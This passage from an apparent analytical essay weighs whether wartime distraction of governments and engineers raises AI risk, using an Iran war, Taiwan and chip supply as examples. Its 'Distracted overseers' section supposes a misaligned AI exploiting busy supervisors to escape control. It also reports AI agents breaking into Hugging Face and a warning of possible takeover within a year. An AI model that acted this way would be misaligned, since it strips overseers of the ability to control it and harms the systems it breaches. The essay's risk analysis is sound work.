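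People who expect companies to solve alignment in time will reasonably care less about lost attention. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were fairly hopeful about AI in general, and 57.5% expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But that question was about AI's overall effect, and someone who expects a good result on balance can still see a serious chance of disaster.

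### When a crisis slows AI as well

A war can slow AI companies down by making electricity more expensive, interrupting the supply of chips or frightening investors. In the first illustration, a delay of 3.6 months would exactly make up for the lost attention, and a longer delay would leave people with more time than if the crisis had never happened. A war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, might delay AI by years. That could reduce the danger on this one measure, but the war would be a catastrophe in itself and might bring two nuclear powers into conflict.

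The Iran war does not seem to have slowed the leading companies much. In early November, more than eight months after the fighting began, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was moving at twice its historical pace. Progress might have been faster in peacetime, but there is no sign of a delay large enough to make up for a serious loss of attention. The objection is therefore weak for this war, though it would be strong for one that stopped chip production.

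### Distracted overseers

If a misaligned AI system could work against its supervisors, it would be more likely to succeed when they were busy, tired or too trusting of their software. A government preoccupied with a war might also take longer to recognise a serious incident and order a response. Some people therefore worry that a crisis would be an especially bad time for an AI system to escape control, and that a system able to follow the news could identify such a time.

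There is almost no direct evidence that lost attention changes the risk from AI. No known incident involves an AI system taking advantage of a war or another crisis. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the Iran war, but nobody has shown that the war distracted the people responsible for the agents.

The indirect evidence is about people. For example, Central Command staff reportedly relied too heavily on Maven, and British planners set pandemic work aside for Brexit. People check less under pressure, and a capable AI system could benefit from that without planning for it.

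Lost attention is a more serious concern if AI could become dangerous soon. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. In Mowshowitz's account, Christiano based this warning on the pace of progress, not on distraction. If Christiano is right, the dangerous period could easily overlap with a war.

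Wars mostly occupy politicians, soldiers and diplomats, while the people who monitor AI systems day to day are engineers at private companies. Distraction is therefore more likely to delay a decision that only a government can make, such as whether to force a company to shut a system down, than to stop anyone noticing a problem. Researchers could eventually use incident records to check whether this happens, if companies and agencies logged when they first learned of each problem and when they acted on it.
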